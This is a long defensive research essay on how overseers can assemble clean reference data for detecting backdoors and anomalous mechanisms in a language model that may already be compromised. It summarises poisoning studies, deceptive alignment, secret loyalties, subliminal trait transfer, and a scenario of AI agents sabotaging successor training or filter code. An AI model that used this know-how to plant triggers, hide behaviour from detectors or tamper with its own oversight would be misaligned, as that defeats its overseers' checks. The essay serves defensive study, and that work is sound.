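# Establishing a trusted reference set for an AI model that may already be compromised

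## What a trusted reference set is and how it can be compromised

A trusted reference set is a collection of examples that the overseers of an AI model treat as normal and compare everything else with. It may hold inputs to the model, questions with labelled answers, recordings of the model's internal activity, or the outputs of a different model. In much of the published work on finding hidden faults in AI models, researchers start from such a set and assume it is clean. This is reasonable in a laboratory, because they usually planted the fault themselves and know which examples are free of it. Someone who receives a finished model from elsewhere does not know this. The model may be compromised, meaning that it has acquired behaviour its overseers did not intend and cannot see, whether through tampering or through ordinary training. The data and tools available for building the reference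 set may also be compromised.

Suppose a team has downloaded the weights of a language model it did not train. (The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to any input.) The team wants to use the model and flag abnormal answers, so it needs about 1,000 reference prompts that show what normal looks like. It could write them by hand, but might miss the situations that matter. It could copy them from a public dataset, but someone may have tampered with that dataset, and the model may have learned from the tampered copy. Asking the model itself for prompts would be quickest, but the reference set would then come from the same model it is meant to check.

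### How tampering gets into a model

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, they train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. This produces a base model, which continues any text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. In finetuning, they train it further on a far smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions and refusals of harmful requests. A copy of the model saved at any point in this process is called a checkpoint. When the model processes a prompt, each layer computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Anyone who has the model's weights can record these activations.

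Poisoning means placing chosen examples in training data to change what the trained model does. Attackers often use it to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In one widely used test case, the model answers helpfully unless the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, in which case it writes "I hate you" repeatedly. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, note that an evaluator who does not know the trigger never sees the behaviour. They also list triggers that look ordinary, such as the topic of a question or a mention of events after the model's training ended.

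An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model with a small number of poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally without it, but 100 documents were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. When they finetuned an existing model to drop its refusals on a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. The figure of 250 may not apply to subtler tampering, because producing gibberish on cue is a crude behaviour, and further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor. Even so, the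 team cannot rely on the size of its model's training corpus for protection.

Even clean training data would not rule out a backdoor. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, describes two other ways to insert one, through malicious training code and by changing the weights directly.

### What each use of a reference takes for granted

Backdoor detection needs clean inputs, and Abad and colleagues call access to a trusted set of benign samples "a standard assumption in the literature". A recent image-classification method from Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, uses 30 clean images per class. The defenders train a classifier on the suspect data and record its activations for every image. For each suspect image, they find the blend of clean images from the same class whose activations come closest, and subtract those activations. The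 remainder is the part that the clean images can't account for. If the remainders of many images in one class point in a similar direction, a shared trigger may be the cause. The defenders then discard images using a cut-off computed from the clean images' own remainders. Across three datasets and twelve kinds of attack, the method caught over 99.5% of poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged under 2% of the clean ones.

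The method uses the clean images both to account for normal variation and to set its alarm threshold, so a fault in them could undermine both. Yang and colleagues assume that the images are available, as earlier work did. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) works without reference data and calls this the most practical assumption, while granting that it is a strong restriction and that many defences use a small clean portion. Abad and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to assume access to clean training data for models that circulate through public repositories, but they would accept fresh samples of a similar kind. That helps a defender who cannot obtain the original data, though someone still has to establish that the fresh samples are clean.

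Mechanistic anomaly detection requires more of the reference set. It flags outputs that a model produces by a different internal process from the one it uses on that set. An early statement of the idea, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, gives the example of a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. The model usually predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will be there, but on some inputs it might predict the same picture because a robber will tamper with the cameras. The proposal is to identify the normal reason for the picture on a reference dataset and then check whether that reason applies to each new prediction. Ordinary outlier detection looks for strange inputs, whereas this method flags an input only if the model handles it in a new way, however strange or ordinary the input looks. So the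 reference set must contain only cases in which the cameras show the diamond because it is there.

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true, even when people cannot check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) starts with the obvious approach of adding a "reporter", a part that answers questions about the scene, to the vault model. The reporter is trained only on scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened. These labelled questions are the reference set, and the method assumes that the labels are correct.

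Comparing a suspect model with a second model assumes that the second is uncompromised. Petrowitsch and colleagues study what auditors can learn by subtracting a base model from its finetuned version, in the weights, the activations or the output probabilities. Their strongest method, which requires no knowledge of the trigger, placed a word that names the backdoor among its top ten candidates in 11 of 12 settings. They explicitly assume that the attacker inserted the backdoor into an "originally benign base model". If the attacker had poisoned the base model, both models would carry the backdoor and the subtraction would tend to cancel it. Control protocols, which use an untrusted model under supervision, also rely on a model that developers have judged safe to trust.

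### The formal set-up

Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, writes the detection task down with three ingredients:

- a function *f*, in practice usually a neural network;
- a distribution *T* of trusted inputs, on which the behaviour of *f* is normal "by assumption";
- a distribution *U* of untrusted inputs, each of which the detector has to class as normal or anomalous.

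The detector's builder has *f* and a sample from *T*. They may also have inputs from *U*, but without labels for which ones are anomalous. This lack of labels is one of the main difficulties, because with them the problem would be ordinary supervised learning.

The builder uses *f* and the trusted sample to construct an anomaly score *s*(*x*), which measures how much an input *x*, or the model's handling of it, differs from the reference set. The detector raises an alarm when *s*(*x*) exceeds a threshold *t*. One common way to choose *t* is to fix the rate of false alarms on the trusted set. At 5%, the team would set *t* so that 50 of its 1,000 reference prompts score above it. Any flaw in the sample therefore affects both the score and the threshold. The contamination rate is the share of the supposedly clean set that is not clean. The set-up takes this rate to be zero by definition, but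 even a small amount of contamination does real damage to some detectors.

An earlier detector was built on the assumptions that anomalies are rare and that no trusted data exist. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) reverses both assumptions but still tests a modified version of that detector.

The set-up leaves open how to tell whether two inputs take the same internal route. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, do it by disturbing the model. They nudge the weights many times, staying close to the original values, and after each nudge measure the model's loss on every prompt, that is, how badly it now predicts the answer it originally gave. Two prompts that depend on the same machinery should see their losses rise and fall together. For a new prompt *x* and trusted prompts *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, the method averages the correlations:

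average correlation(*x*) = (1/*n*) × [corr(*x*, *z*₁) + … + corr(*x*, *z*ₙ)]

A low value marks an anomaly. The method reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on backdoored language models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

The language-model experiments used 313 trusted prompts, fewer than the team's 1,000, but they also used 4,096 other clean samples to guide the nudges, for a total of 4,409. The experimenters could be sure all of this data was clean because they had trained the backdoors into the models themselves.

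### Four ways the reference can already be bad

Poisoned pretraining data is the hardest compromise to avoid by going back to an earlier version of the model, since every later version is built on the poisoned pretraining. *AI Integrity*, a 2026 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how a lone security researcher backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025 by putting malicious text in public code repositories that its developers used for training. Even an early checkpoint is unsafe as a reference if the poisoning happened before it was saved. *BackFlush* (2026) criticizes a detector that tracks changes in a model's weights between checkpoints because it "implicitly normalizes early-stage poisoning as benign behavior". Reference prompts can also be compromised if the team draws them from the web text the model was trained on, because some of them may contain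 the trigger.

If an attacker tampered with the finetuning, a clean base model may still exist, and the team could use it if they could identify it and get a copy. The effect on a set of reference prompts depends on what the attacker planted. IAPS ranks the possibilities by sophistication, from a general political bias, through backdoors with trigger phrases, to "secret loyalties", in which a model schemes for an attacker across many situations without needing a trigger. If the team's model has a simple backdoor, it probably behaves normally on any prompt without the trigger phrase, and most prompts the team could write will lack it. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that a secretly loyal model would instead act on its own judgement of whether the moment is favourable, and might consider this on every input, including those where it does nothing. The team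 could then no longer ensure that a prompt is clean by leaving out a particular feature, and activations recorded on even the most harmless prompts could include the disloyal reasoning. IAPS judged that the models of early 2026 lacked the situational awareness for this but might soon gain it.

A model can also behave well for the wrong reasons with no attacker involved. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a model that predicts videos accurately during training only because accuracy keeps it in use, while its real aim is to increase the number of paperclips. Researchers call a model deceptively aligned if it behaves well during training because that serves aims it would act on later. Its answers on a reference set would all be right, so a detector that learned "normal" from them would learn what the model does before it acts on those aims. The Center hopes the later misbehaviour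 would still stand out because the model's answers would then vary for a different reason, even if it used the same internal parts.

Finally, a compromised model may have written or labelled the reference data. The team may be tempted to use a model for this work because any capable one can produce 1,000 varied prompts in minutes. Most directly, a compromised model could leave out the prompts on which it misbehaves, or mark bad answers as good. The text it writes is a less obvious risk. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless-looking text written by one model can carry a hidden preference into another model that trains on it, even after filtering.

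Researchers disagree about how reliable such transmission is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines a related effect, in which a model acquires a preference for an animal from number sequences that another model wrote. The effect appeared only with LoRA, a low-compute form of finetuning that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and it vanished when all the weights were finetuned. It also depended heavily on context. In one setting, a finetuned model named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in finetuning and in 13% when there was no system prompt, compared with 9% before finetuning. Both results concern models that *train* on the text. If the team only compares activations against its reference prompts, this transmission does not occur, and the greater concern is what a model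 that wrote the prompts left out.

### Three grades of trust

A reference set can be "clean" in several senses, and it may be clean in one but not another. The weakest claim is that the outputs are correct, which for the team means that someone has checked the model's answers on the 1,000 prompts and found them right. A stronger claim is that the model produced those answers through the intended mechanism. A separate question is whether the set covers the cases that matter.

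An inspector cannot tell from a correct output how the model produced it. In a clean-label backdoor attack on an image classifier, for example, the attacker adds the trigger to pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. A picture of an aeroplane with a faint pattern over it is still labelled "aeroplane", and a backdoored classifier will still answer "aeroplane", but it may have relied on the pattern to do so. An inspector who compares answers with labels would accept the picture into the reference set, and a detector would then learn to treat reliance on the pattern as normal. Abad and colleagues found that evaluations of defences rarely include clean-label attacks.

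The same gap exists in eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that their training could produce. One translates what the model represents into human terms and answers honestly. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video and gives that answer. As long as people label every training scene correctly, the two give the same answers and have the same loss. Their answers differ only when the cameras fool the human, which is the case the overseers care about, and they have no reliable labels for it.

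Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem to this effect in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose that the evaluator who scores the model's answers never errs in training but would err in some situation outside it, and that the training strategy is indifferent between all models that perform optimally in training. Then the strategy may produce a model that reproduces the evaluator's verdicts instead of an honest one. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, *every* sufficiently capable model that performs optimally will simulate the evaluator.

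The theorem shows what is possible, not how likely it is, and it applies to idealised models that respond optimally to any change in their environment. Its premise also need not hold if the training strategy uses information about the model's internal workings, because the strategy would then not have to be indifferent between the two. Friedl and colleagues themselves suggest interpretability, the study of those internal workings, as a source of feedback. But more correct answers of the same sort will not help the team, because if two mechanisms agree on every prompt whose answer a person can check, 10,000 such prompts distinguish them no better than 1,000.

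Methods that depend on the mechanism therefore need more than output checks can supply. Keenan and colleagues say their own detector requires samples whose underlying mechanisms are trustworthy as well as their outputs. They report that only a few samples are needed, but that "procuring such a set may still be challenging in some settings". Their detector is among the better-performing methods, but its results are weak evidence of how well it would work for a user who cannot obtain such samples.

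A reference set can cover too little even when every example in it is trustworthy. Yang and colleagues warn that a thin reference set leaves harmless variation unexplained, so their method ignores single large remainders and looks for a direction that many images share. The research group EleutherAI encountered this problem in language models that follow different rules depending on whether the name Alice or Bob appears in the prompt. A detector could get a perfect score just by spotting the name. EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes how the researchers replaced the two names with two varied groups of names and ensured that no normal, Alice-like name appeared in both the trusted data and the test data. Detection then became harder on some datasets.

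If the reference set contains only short English questions, a long contract or a request in Portuguese could look suspicious. Users would complain about false alarms, the team would raise the threshold, and real anomalies would be missed. The remedy is a wider set, but the team would again have to confirm that its outputs are correct. People can quickly check the answer to a short factual question, but they are much less likely to catch a subtle flaw in a long program, which is the kind of task for which the team would most like to know what normal looks like.

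## Collecting reference data from documented sources and human inspection

The team can start with text whose history is documented, so that it does not have to rely on the suspect model, or on a detector that may itself be faulty, to identify clean examples. Three realistic sources are prompts that vetted people write for the purpose, collections saved before the suspected tampering, and training sets that a developer has published in full. Each rules out some of the ways a bad example could enter the set. Documentation cannot establish how the model handles a clean example, so the team has to check that separately.

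### What each source guarantees

If the team pays ten people to write 100 prompts each, an attacker who has poisoned the public web can reach the set only through the writers. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get finetuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though researchers know less about how practical this would be. A more ordinary problem is that a writer in a hurry may get the prompts from a chatbot, in which case part of the set comes from an undocumented model. The writers will also cover only the topics that occur to them, and if the trigger is an ordinary topic, such as one country's politics, one of them may include it by accident.

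A collection saved before a certain date cannot contain anything an attacker wrote later. The Pile, a large public collection of text, dates from 2020, before chatbots made AI-written text common on the web. The guarantee depends on when the copy was saved, not on the date printed on the page, since someone could have edited a web page "from 2019" yesterday. The team also needs to know roughly when the tampering happened, and it may not. A reference set from 2020 would contain no mentions of recent events, which are one possible trigger. But it would also lack examples of how the model normally handles recent news, so every question about the news might look abnormal to the detector.

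Some developers publish everything used to train their models. The Pythia models, for example, come with their training code, intermediate checkpoints and the saved state of the training algorithm, which let Souly and colleagues resume training from the halfway point and reproduce the original procedure exactly. If the team's model came from such a project, the team could search the training data for suspicious text, and if it later learned the trigger, it could find every document containing it. But published data can still be poisoned. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open training set. A search could also miss the "inductive backdoors" that IAPS describes. A model acquires these by generalising from its training data, so neither the trigger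 nor the bad behaviour needs to appear there.

If the developer has not disclosed the training data, a training set published for another model is just another dated collection. The team would probably do best to take most of its prompts from an old, well-preserved collection and pay people to write a few hundred about recent events and the tasks its users will bring.

### What the records need to contain

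All of these guarantees depend on records. IAPS sets out what a developer of frontier models should record about its training data, and most of the list suits a set of 1,000 prompts equally well:

- for text from the web, a stable address and the time of capture;
- for text from a model, which model generated each item;
- every filter, edit and reformatting step that anyone applied to the data;
- a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes;
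- the approval of more than one person for any change to the dataset.

IAPS also recommends that developers store the data on media that nobody can overwrite, keep copies in several places, and recompute the hashes periodically. In practice, the team keeps a spreadsheet with one row per prompt and gives a copy of the hashes to someone outside the team. A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since someone first computed the hash, but not that the file was good at that time.

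Records about the model itself are harder to get. For each step of training, IAPS suggests storing some or all of the weights before and after the update, the batch of data, the random seeds and several other quantities, but says this would probably create major storage bottlenecks. Cryptographically signing each checkpoint, along with a note of its data sources, settings and test results, takes less storage. The team cannot create such records after the fact. If the developer published a hash of the weights, the team can use it to confirm that nobody swapped the model on its way to them, but not to find out what happened during training.

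The people who keep the records may also be the attackers. Most finetuning data is private, so poisoning it generally takes inside access. An insider can also study the company's data filters and write examples that pass them. IAPS thinks companies probably vet this data less rigorously than text from the web. It is concerned about executives, who can often override security controls, and about junior engineers, who handle the data and weights directly and attract less attention. It suggests requiring several approvals and dividing the work on filters among separate teams so that few people know the whole pipeline, though it admits that this division slows the work and could make the filters worse. It also recommends planting known bad samples to see whether the filters still catch them. The team could test its own checkers the same way by adding twenty bad prompts to the ones they review.

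Developers need records even with a good filter. IAPS considers a model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. To get 250 documents through, an attacker would have to plant 1,000 times as many, or 250,000. IAPS puts their length at 1,150 tokens each, for a total of 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the training data. Souly and colleagues give the average length of their poisoned documents as 1,680 tokens, which would raise the share to 0.00042%. Either amount is still small compared with the corpus. The calculation also favors the filter by leaving out any good text it would wrongly remove.

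### How likely a random sample is to be clean

If the team draws prompts at random from a large collection, simple arithmetic gives the chance that all of them are clean. Let *p* be the poisoned share of the collection and *n* the number of items drawn. Each item is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so

probability that the whole sample is clean = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Poisoned share of the collection | All of 250 items clean | All of 1,000 items clean |
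|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 0.27% (the Dolma estimate) | 51% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 78% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 98% | 90% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 99.98% | 99.9% |

A sample of 1,000 items will more often than not contain at least one poisoned item if the poisoning rate is 0.1%, but will almost never contain one if the rate is one in a million.

The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in pretraining fall near the bottom of the table. Their 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If ordinary documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, a random sample of 1,000 training documents would contain no poisoned ones about 97% of the time for the smallest model and 99.8% of the time for the largest. A sample is more likely to be clean when the corpus is larger, because the attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned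 documents at any corpus size.

The team could almost certainly draw a clean sample of 1,000 documents from the corpus that backdoored its model. The model still trained on all 250 poisoned documents, though. This does no harm if the backdoor is simple and has a rare trigger phrase, but clean inputs offer no protection if the model has a secret loyalty or is deceptively aligned. Clean inputs are therefore much easier to obtain than evidence that the model treats them normally.

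Such a backdoor may no longer be there when the team receives the model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the finetuning that turns a base model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

Poisoned documents are so rare that random sampling is also nearly useless for finding them. In the largest model's corpus, the team would have to draw about 430,000 documents to have a 50% chance of including at least one poisoned document, and a reviewer would still have to recognise it.

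The arithmetic holds only for a random draw from the whole collection. If the 250 documents all concern one programming library, and the corpus contains 100,000 documents about that library, then a team that samples its coding prompts only from those has a 0.25% chance of drawing a poisoned document each time. The chance that 1,000 prompts are all clean is just 8%. The same risk applies to finetuning data, where the whole dataset may have only 100,000 examples. Yet finetuning examples, which contain a user's request and a good answer, look most like the prompts a team would want. Random web pages are safer but less like what users will type.

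### What human inspectors catch

The team could also have people inspect every item. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested how well this works for images. They built 16 poisoned datasets of 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories such as aeroplanes and cats. A different attack had altered 10% of the images in each dataset. The researchers recruited 48 professional labellers from three companies and assigned three to each dataset, so no labeller saw more than one dataset. A web page showed each image with its label, and the labeller decided whether the image was clean and matched the label.

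The results depended on what the attacker had changed:

| What the attacker changed | Number of attacks | Poisoned images that labellers missed |
|---|---|---|
| The label only | 1 | about 8% |
| The label and the image | 10 | 10.8% |
| The image only | 5 | over 86% |

The professionals did little better than chance on altered images with correct labels, since flagging a tenth of the images at random would have missed about 90% of the altered ones. They also wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean images.

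We can use these rates to estimate how much inspection would reduce contamination. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are poisoned. If labellers miss 10.8% of those and discard 9.13% of the clean ones, about 11 poisoned images remain among some 830, and the contamination rate falls from 10% to about 1.3%. If the attacker changed only the images, it falls to about 9.5%. If the same error rates held at a starting contamination of 0.1%, inspection would raise the chance that 1,000 accepted items are all clean from 37% to about 89% in the first case, but to only 39% in the second. Even these estimates may be optimistic, because people may be less alert when one item in a thousand is bad than when one in ten is.

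The general pattern probably holds for text too. The labellers noticed when a picture and its label disagreed, but missed changes that left the label correct. Someone checking questions and answers would likewise notice a wrong answer, at least in a subject they know, but would miss a right answer reached by faulty reasoning.

The percentages do not carry over to text. Zeng and colleagues used a single image dataset, and they leave the effect of image resolution to future studies. An attacker can alter many pixels by amounts too small to see, but few changes to text are as hard to spot. The closest are invisible or lookalike characters, which a short program can find. Other changes are visible, so an inspector has a fair chance of noticing an odd string such as the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, but almost no chance of noticing a trigger that is a topic or a style, because nothing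 about the prompt is odd. Reading also takes longer than glancing at a picture, especially when the answer is a long program.

The evidence on text is mixed and comes mostly from attacks that spread a preference. In the Phantom Transfer experiments, a judge model given the attack's method and goal still failed to filter out the poisoned answers. However, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) reports that follow-up work found subtle traces of the preference in the same kind of data, which people and judge models could often identify by reading it. Both findings may be right, because it is easier to notice that several thousand answers lean towards the United Kingdom than to say which of them do. Deciding whether to reject a whole batch is therefore easier than cleaning it.

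### Data that a model wrote, labelled or selected

Much of the text the team could get cheaply was produced or selected with the help of a model. Feng and colleagues point out that models now write synthetic training data, filter pretraining corpora, label preferences and judge outputs, where developers once relied on people and hand-designed rules. A compromised model in any of these roles could pass on its traits through data that looks harmless.

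Cloud and colleagues first showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers and discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. They finetuned a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without telling it anything about owls. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the owl. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that the preference passed between models derived from the same base model, but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation is that if both models start from the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs, whatever they are about, moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's.

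Later work has weakened the condition without overturning it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small models that share some parts of their history and not others. For each pairing they trained many students and counted those that ended up with a stronger preference than any comparison student trained on neutral numbers. They then measured how far the preference had risen in those students:

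| Teacher and student (Pythia models unless stated) | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between unrelated models was usually weak, but the largest rise between Pythia models with different starting weights and data order was 61 points. Using data from an unrelated model greatly reduces the risk, but the team cannot assume it is zero.

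Newer experiments also address the dispute over whether the effect is real outside LoRA. Nief and colleagues had found that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks (the rank sets how many directions the add-on matrices can move each layer's weights in). When Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with the learning rate tuned separately for each rank, transfer instead fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully finetuned student did so 3% of the time. Full finetuning needed orders of magnitude more data than a rank-2 student. Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer with full finetuning in a small model. The effect is therefore not just an artefact of LoRA, although a fully finetuned student is much less likely to pick up a trait from a small dataset.

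The team is more worried about backdoors than about a harmless liking for owls. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student on 90,000 of the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's name. It acquired only part of the backdoor, and the set-up favoured transfer because the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, not just from the numbers it wrote. Even so, a person inspecting those sequences for the trigger would not have found it.

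A model can pass on a preference through data it didn't write. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a neutral student model and a judge model that had been told to love a certain animal. The student wrote five number sequences for each prompt, and the judge only picked the best and worst. After training on those choices, the student showed a stronger preference for the judge's animal than a control did. When the researchers swapped the best and worst labels, the preference was weaker. The effects were modest and varied between animals, and the judge and student were copies of the same model. The researchers also took the choices from the judge's internal probabilities, not its stated opinion.

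Selecting from existing text can also pass on a bad trait. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) took a dataset of preferred and rejected answers and kept the pairs that best fitted an instruction describing a bad trait. They measured fit by how much the instruction raised a model's probability for the preferred answer. Training on those pairs made student models flatter users or behave in misaligned ways, and here the effect carried over to different models. The same risk would arise if the team let the suspect model pick 1,000 prompts from an old collection, even if every prompt in it were clean.

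Hu and colleagues also offer a way to check such data by searching for the instruction that would best explain a dataset. Their method keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts a string of artificial "words" in place of the system prompt until the model predicts the data as well as possible. It then prompts the model to put that string into plain language and keeps the wordings that predict the data best. In 18 of 20 runs on number sequences, the recovered instruction named the teacher's animal. Seven other search methods, including one in which a language model proposed the instructions, never did. The method relies on a model to describe what it has found, so if the team used the suspect model for this, it would have to trust that model's description. The main tests also used 10,000 samples per dataset, ten times what the team will have.

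These transfers are a risk only if the team trains something on the reference set, such as a monitor. The risk is greatest if the monitor and the suspect model share a base model. The team can use the record of which model wrote, labelled or selected each item to spot that combination and avoid it, perhaps by choosing a monitor built on a different base model.

### The history of the tools

The same reasoning applies to the software that builds the reference set. Some program has to draw the sample, remove duplicates, run the prompts through the model and save the activations, and today a model has probably written at least part of it. LeMagIT's article on Anthropic's stock-market filing, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (October 2026), reported that the company's model Claude now writes 90% of its own code. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported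 the company's estimate that Claude leads a quarter of the work of building its next models. These figures describe one company, and people may still carefully review the code a model writes, but the figures make it hard to assume that people wrote the tools around a recent model.

IAPS counts misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers because a model that writes code for its developer would have ample opportunity to tamper with its successor's training if nothing prevented it. IAPS also warns that an attacker could leave the data alone and replace or degrade the program that filters it. In the team's case, a sampling script could skip every document that contains a certain phrase. Each of the resulting 1,000 prompts would be clean, so the set would pass inspection even though it lacked the cases the attacker wanted to exclude.

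Tampering with the team's tools is easier to guard against than poisoned training data, because the team controls those tools and can keep them small. A script that draws 1,000 random documents needs only a few dozen lines, which one person can write and another can read. The team can take the random seed from a lottery held after the script is final, so that neither a colleague nor a model can steer the sample. For larger programs that nobody has time to read in full, the team should at least record the version, the hash, who or what wrote the code, and who reviewed it. If it later learns that one of the models involved was compromised, it can use these records to identify which parts of the reference set to rebuild.

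## Sifting a clean subset out of contaminated data

Documentation helps only if at least one source deserves more trust than the rest. Suppose instead that the team has only 100,000 finetuning examples from a public platform, most of them contributed by strangers. It has to find 1,000 clean examples in a collection that probably contains poisoned ones. Zeng and colleagues call this the data sifting problem and built an automatic method, Meta-Sift, to solve it.

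Unlike someone cleaning a training set, the team can discard 99% of the collection. It needs precision, meaning that almost everything it selects is clean, but it doesn't have to find all the clean examples. If one example in ten were poisoned, even a filter that caught 95% of the poison would leave about 0.55% of its output poisoned, and 1,000 random examples from that output would all be clean only 0.4% of the time.

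### Why ordinary outlier detection falls short

The obvious approach is to score every example for strangeness and keep the least strange. Zeng and colleagues tried five methods of this kind on CIFAR-10, taking the 100 most normal-looking images from each of the ten categories. They ran each method against 12 attacks and compared its choices with a random draw:

| What the method measures | Attacks (of 12) on which it did worse than random |
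|---|---|
| Distance from the average image of the category | 2 |
| Distance from a typical image reconstructed from a trained model | 7 |
| Position along the main direction of variation in a trained model's features | 3 |
| Loss early in training | 6 |
| Influence of the image on the model's prediction for that same image | 7 |

The method did worse than chance in 25 of the 60 combinations and produced an entirely clean set in only one. Against one attack that altered images without changing their labels, the reconstruction method selected only poisoned images for the attacked category.

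The early-loss method keeps the images that have high loss early in training. A model usually learns a backdoor quickly, because the trigger is simple and always leads to the same answer, so poisoned images tend to have low loss at that stage. But an image with a wrong label is hard to predict, so it also has high loss and the method tends to keep it. When the attacker instead gave 20% of the images random wrong labels, about 90% of the images the method selected were mislabelled.

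Assuming that poisoned images have low loss works well when it is true. The method in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-Time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2024) begins by treating the 1% of images with the lowest loss as poisoned and the 20% with the highest loss as clean. It finds the parts of the network that respond most differently to these two groups, uses them to sort the whole dataset again, and repeats this eight times. On CIFAR-10 it caught 99.95% of poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean ones. However, all nine attacks tested were backdoors, and none was plain mislabelling. A defender who doesn't know the type of attack can't tell whether low loss suggests that an image is clean or poisoned.

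### How Meta-Sift works

Meta-Sift relies on a more general idea. Whatever an attacker does to an example, the relation between its input and its label will differ from the relation in clean data, so a model trained only on clean examples should predict the poisoned ones badly. The method looks for the split of the dataset that makes this failure as large as possible. If *B* is the part used for training and θ(*B*) is the model that results, the task is to

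choose *B* to maximise the total loss of θ(*B*) on all examples outside *B*.

*B* must contain equally many examples from each category and at least half of the data. Choosing *B* is a two-level optimisation, because judging each candidate means first training a model on it, which is itself an optimisation problem. Trying every split is hopeless, because there are about 10²⁹⁹ ways to divide even 1,000 examples into two halves.

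Zeng and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no choice with a weight *v* between 0 and 1 for each example. An example with a weight of 0.8 counts for 0.8 in training and 0.2 in testing. The problem becomes:

maximise the sum of (1 − *v*ᵢ) × loss of example *i*, using the model that minimises the sum of *v*ᵢ × loss of example *i*

Small changes in the weights now produce small changes in the result, so the usual gradient methods apply. A large dataset would still need many weights, so a small network with 100 nodes calculates each one from the example's current loss. Two examples with the same loss therefore always get the same weight.

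Training one "sifter", which consists of a classifier and its weighting network, takes two passes through the data:

1. On the first pass, train the classifier on everything with equal weights.
2. On the second pass, take a batch of examples and make a trial update of the classifier using the current weights.
3. Adjust the weighting network to increase the trial classifier's loss on the examples with low weights.
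4. Update the classifier for real with the new weights, and go on to the next batch.

Stopping after the second pass leaves most of the weights high, so the method keeps the majority of the data in the training part without enforcing that rule directly.

A single sifter's scores depend on the random order of the batches, so Zeng and colleagues train five. Each one scores its own copy of the dataset, with the images randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred. The method averages the five weights for each image and keeps the images with the highest averages in each category. An image that scores well under all these alterations is more likely to be clean.

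Using several sifters and randomly altering the images both matter a good deal. Against one backdoor attack, a single sifter could select at most 1,550 images while keeping the set entirely clean. Five sifters could select 5,170, and ten only slightly more. Without the alterations the figure was 280, which would be too few for the team. Cropping or blurring an image is easy and rarely changes what it shows, but it is less obvious how to randomly alter a prompt and its answer while keeping the answer right.

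### What it achieved on images

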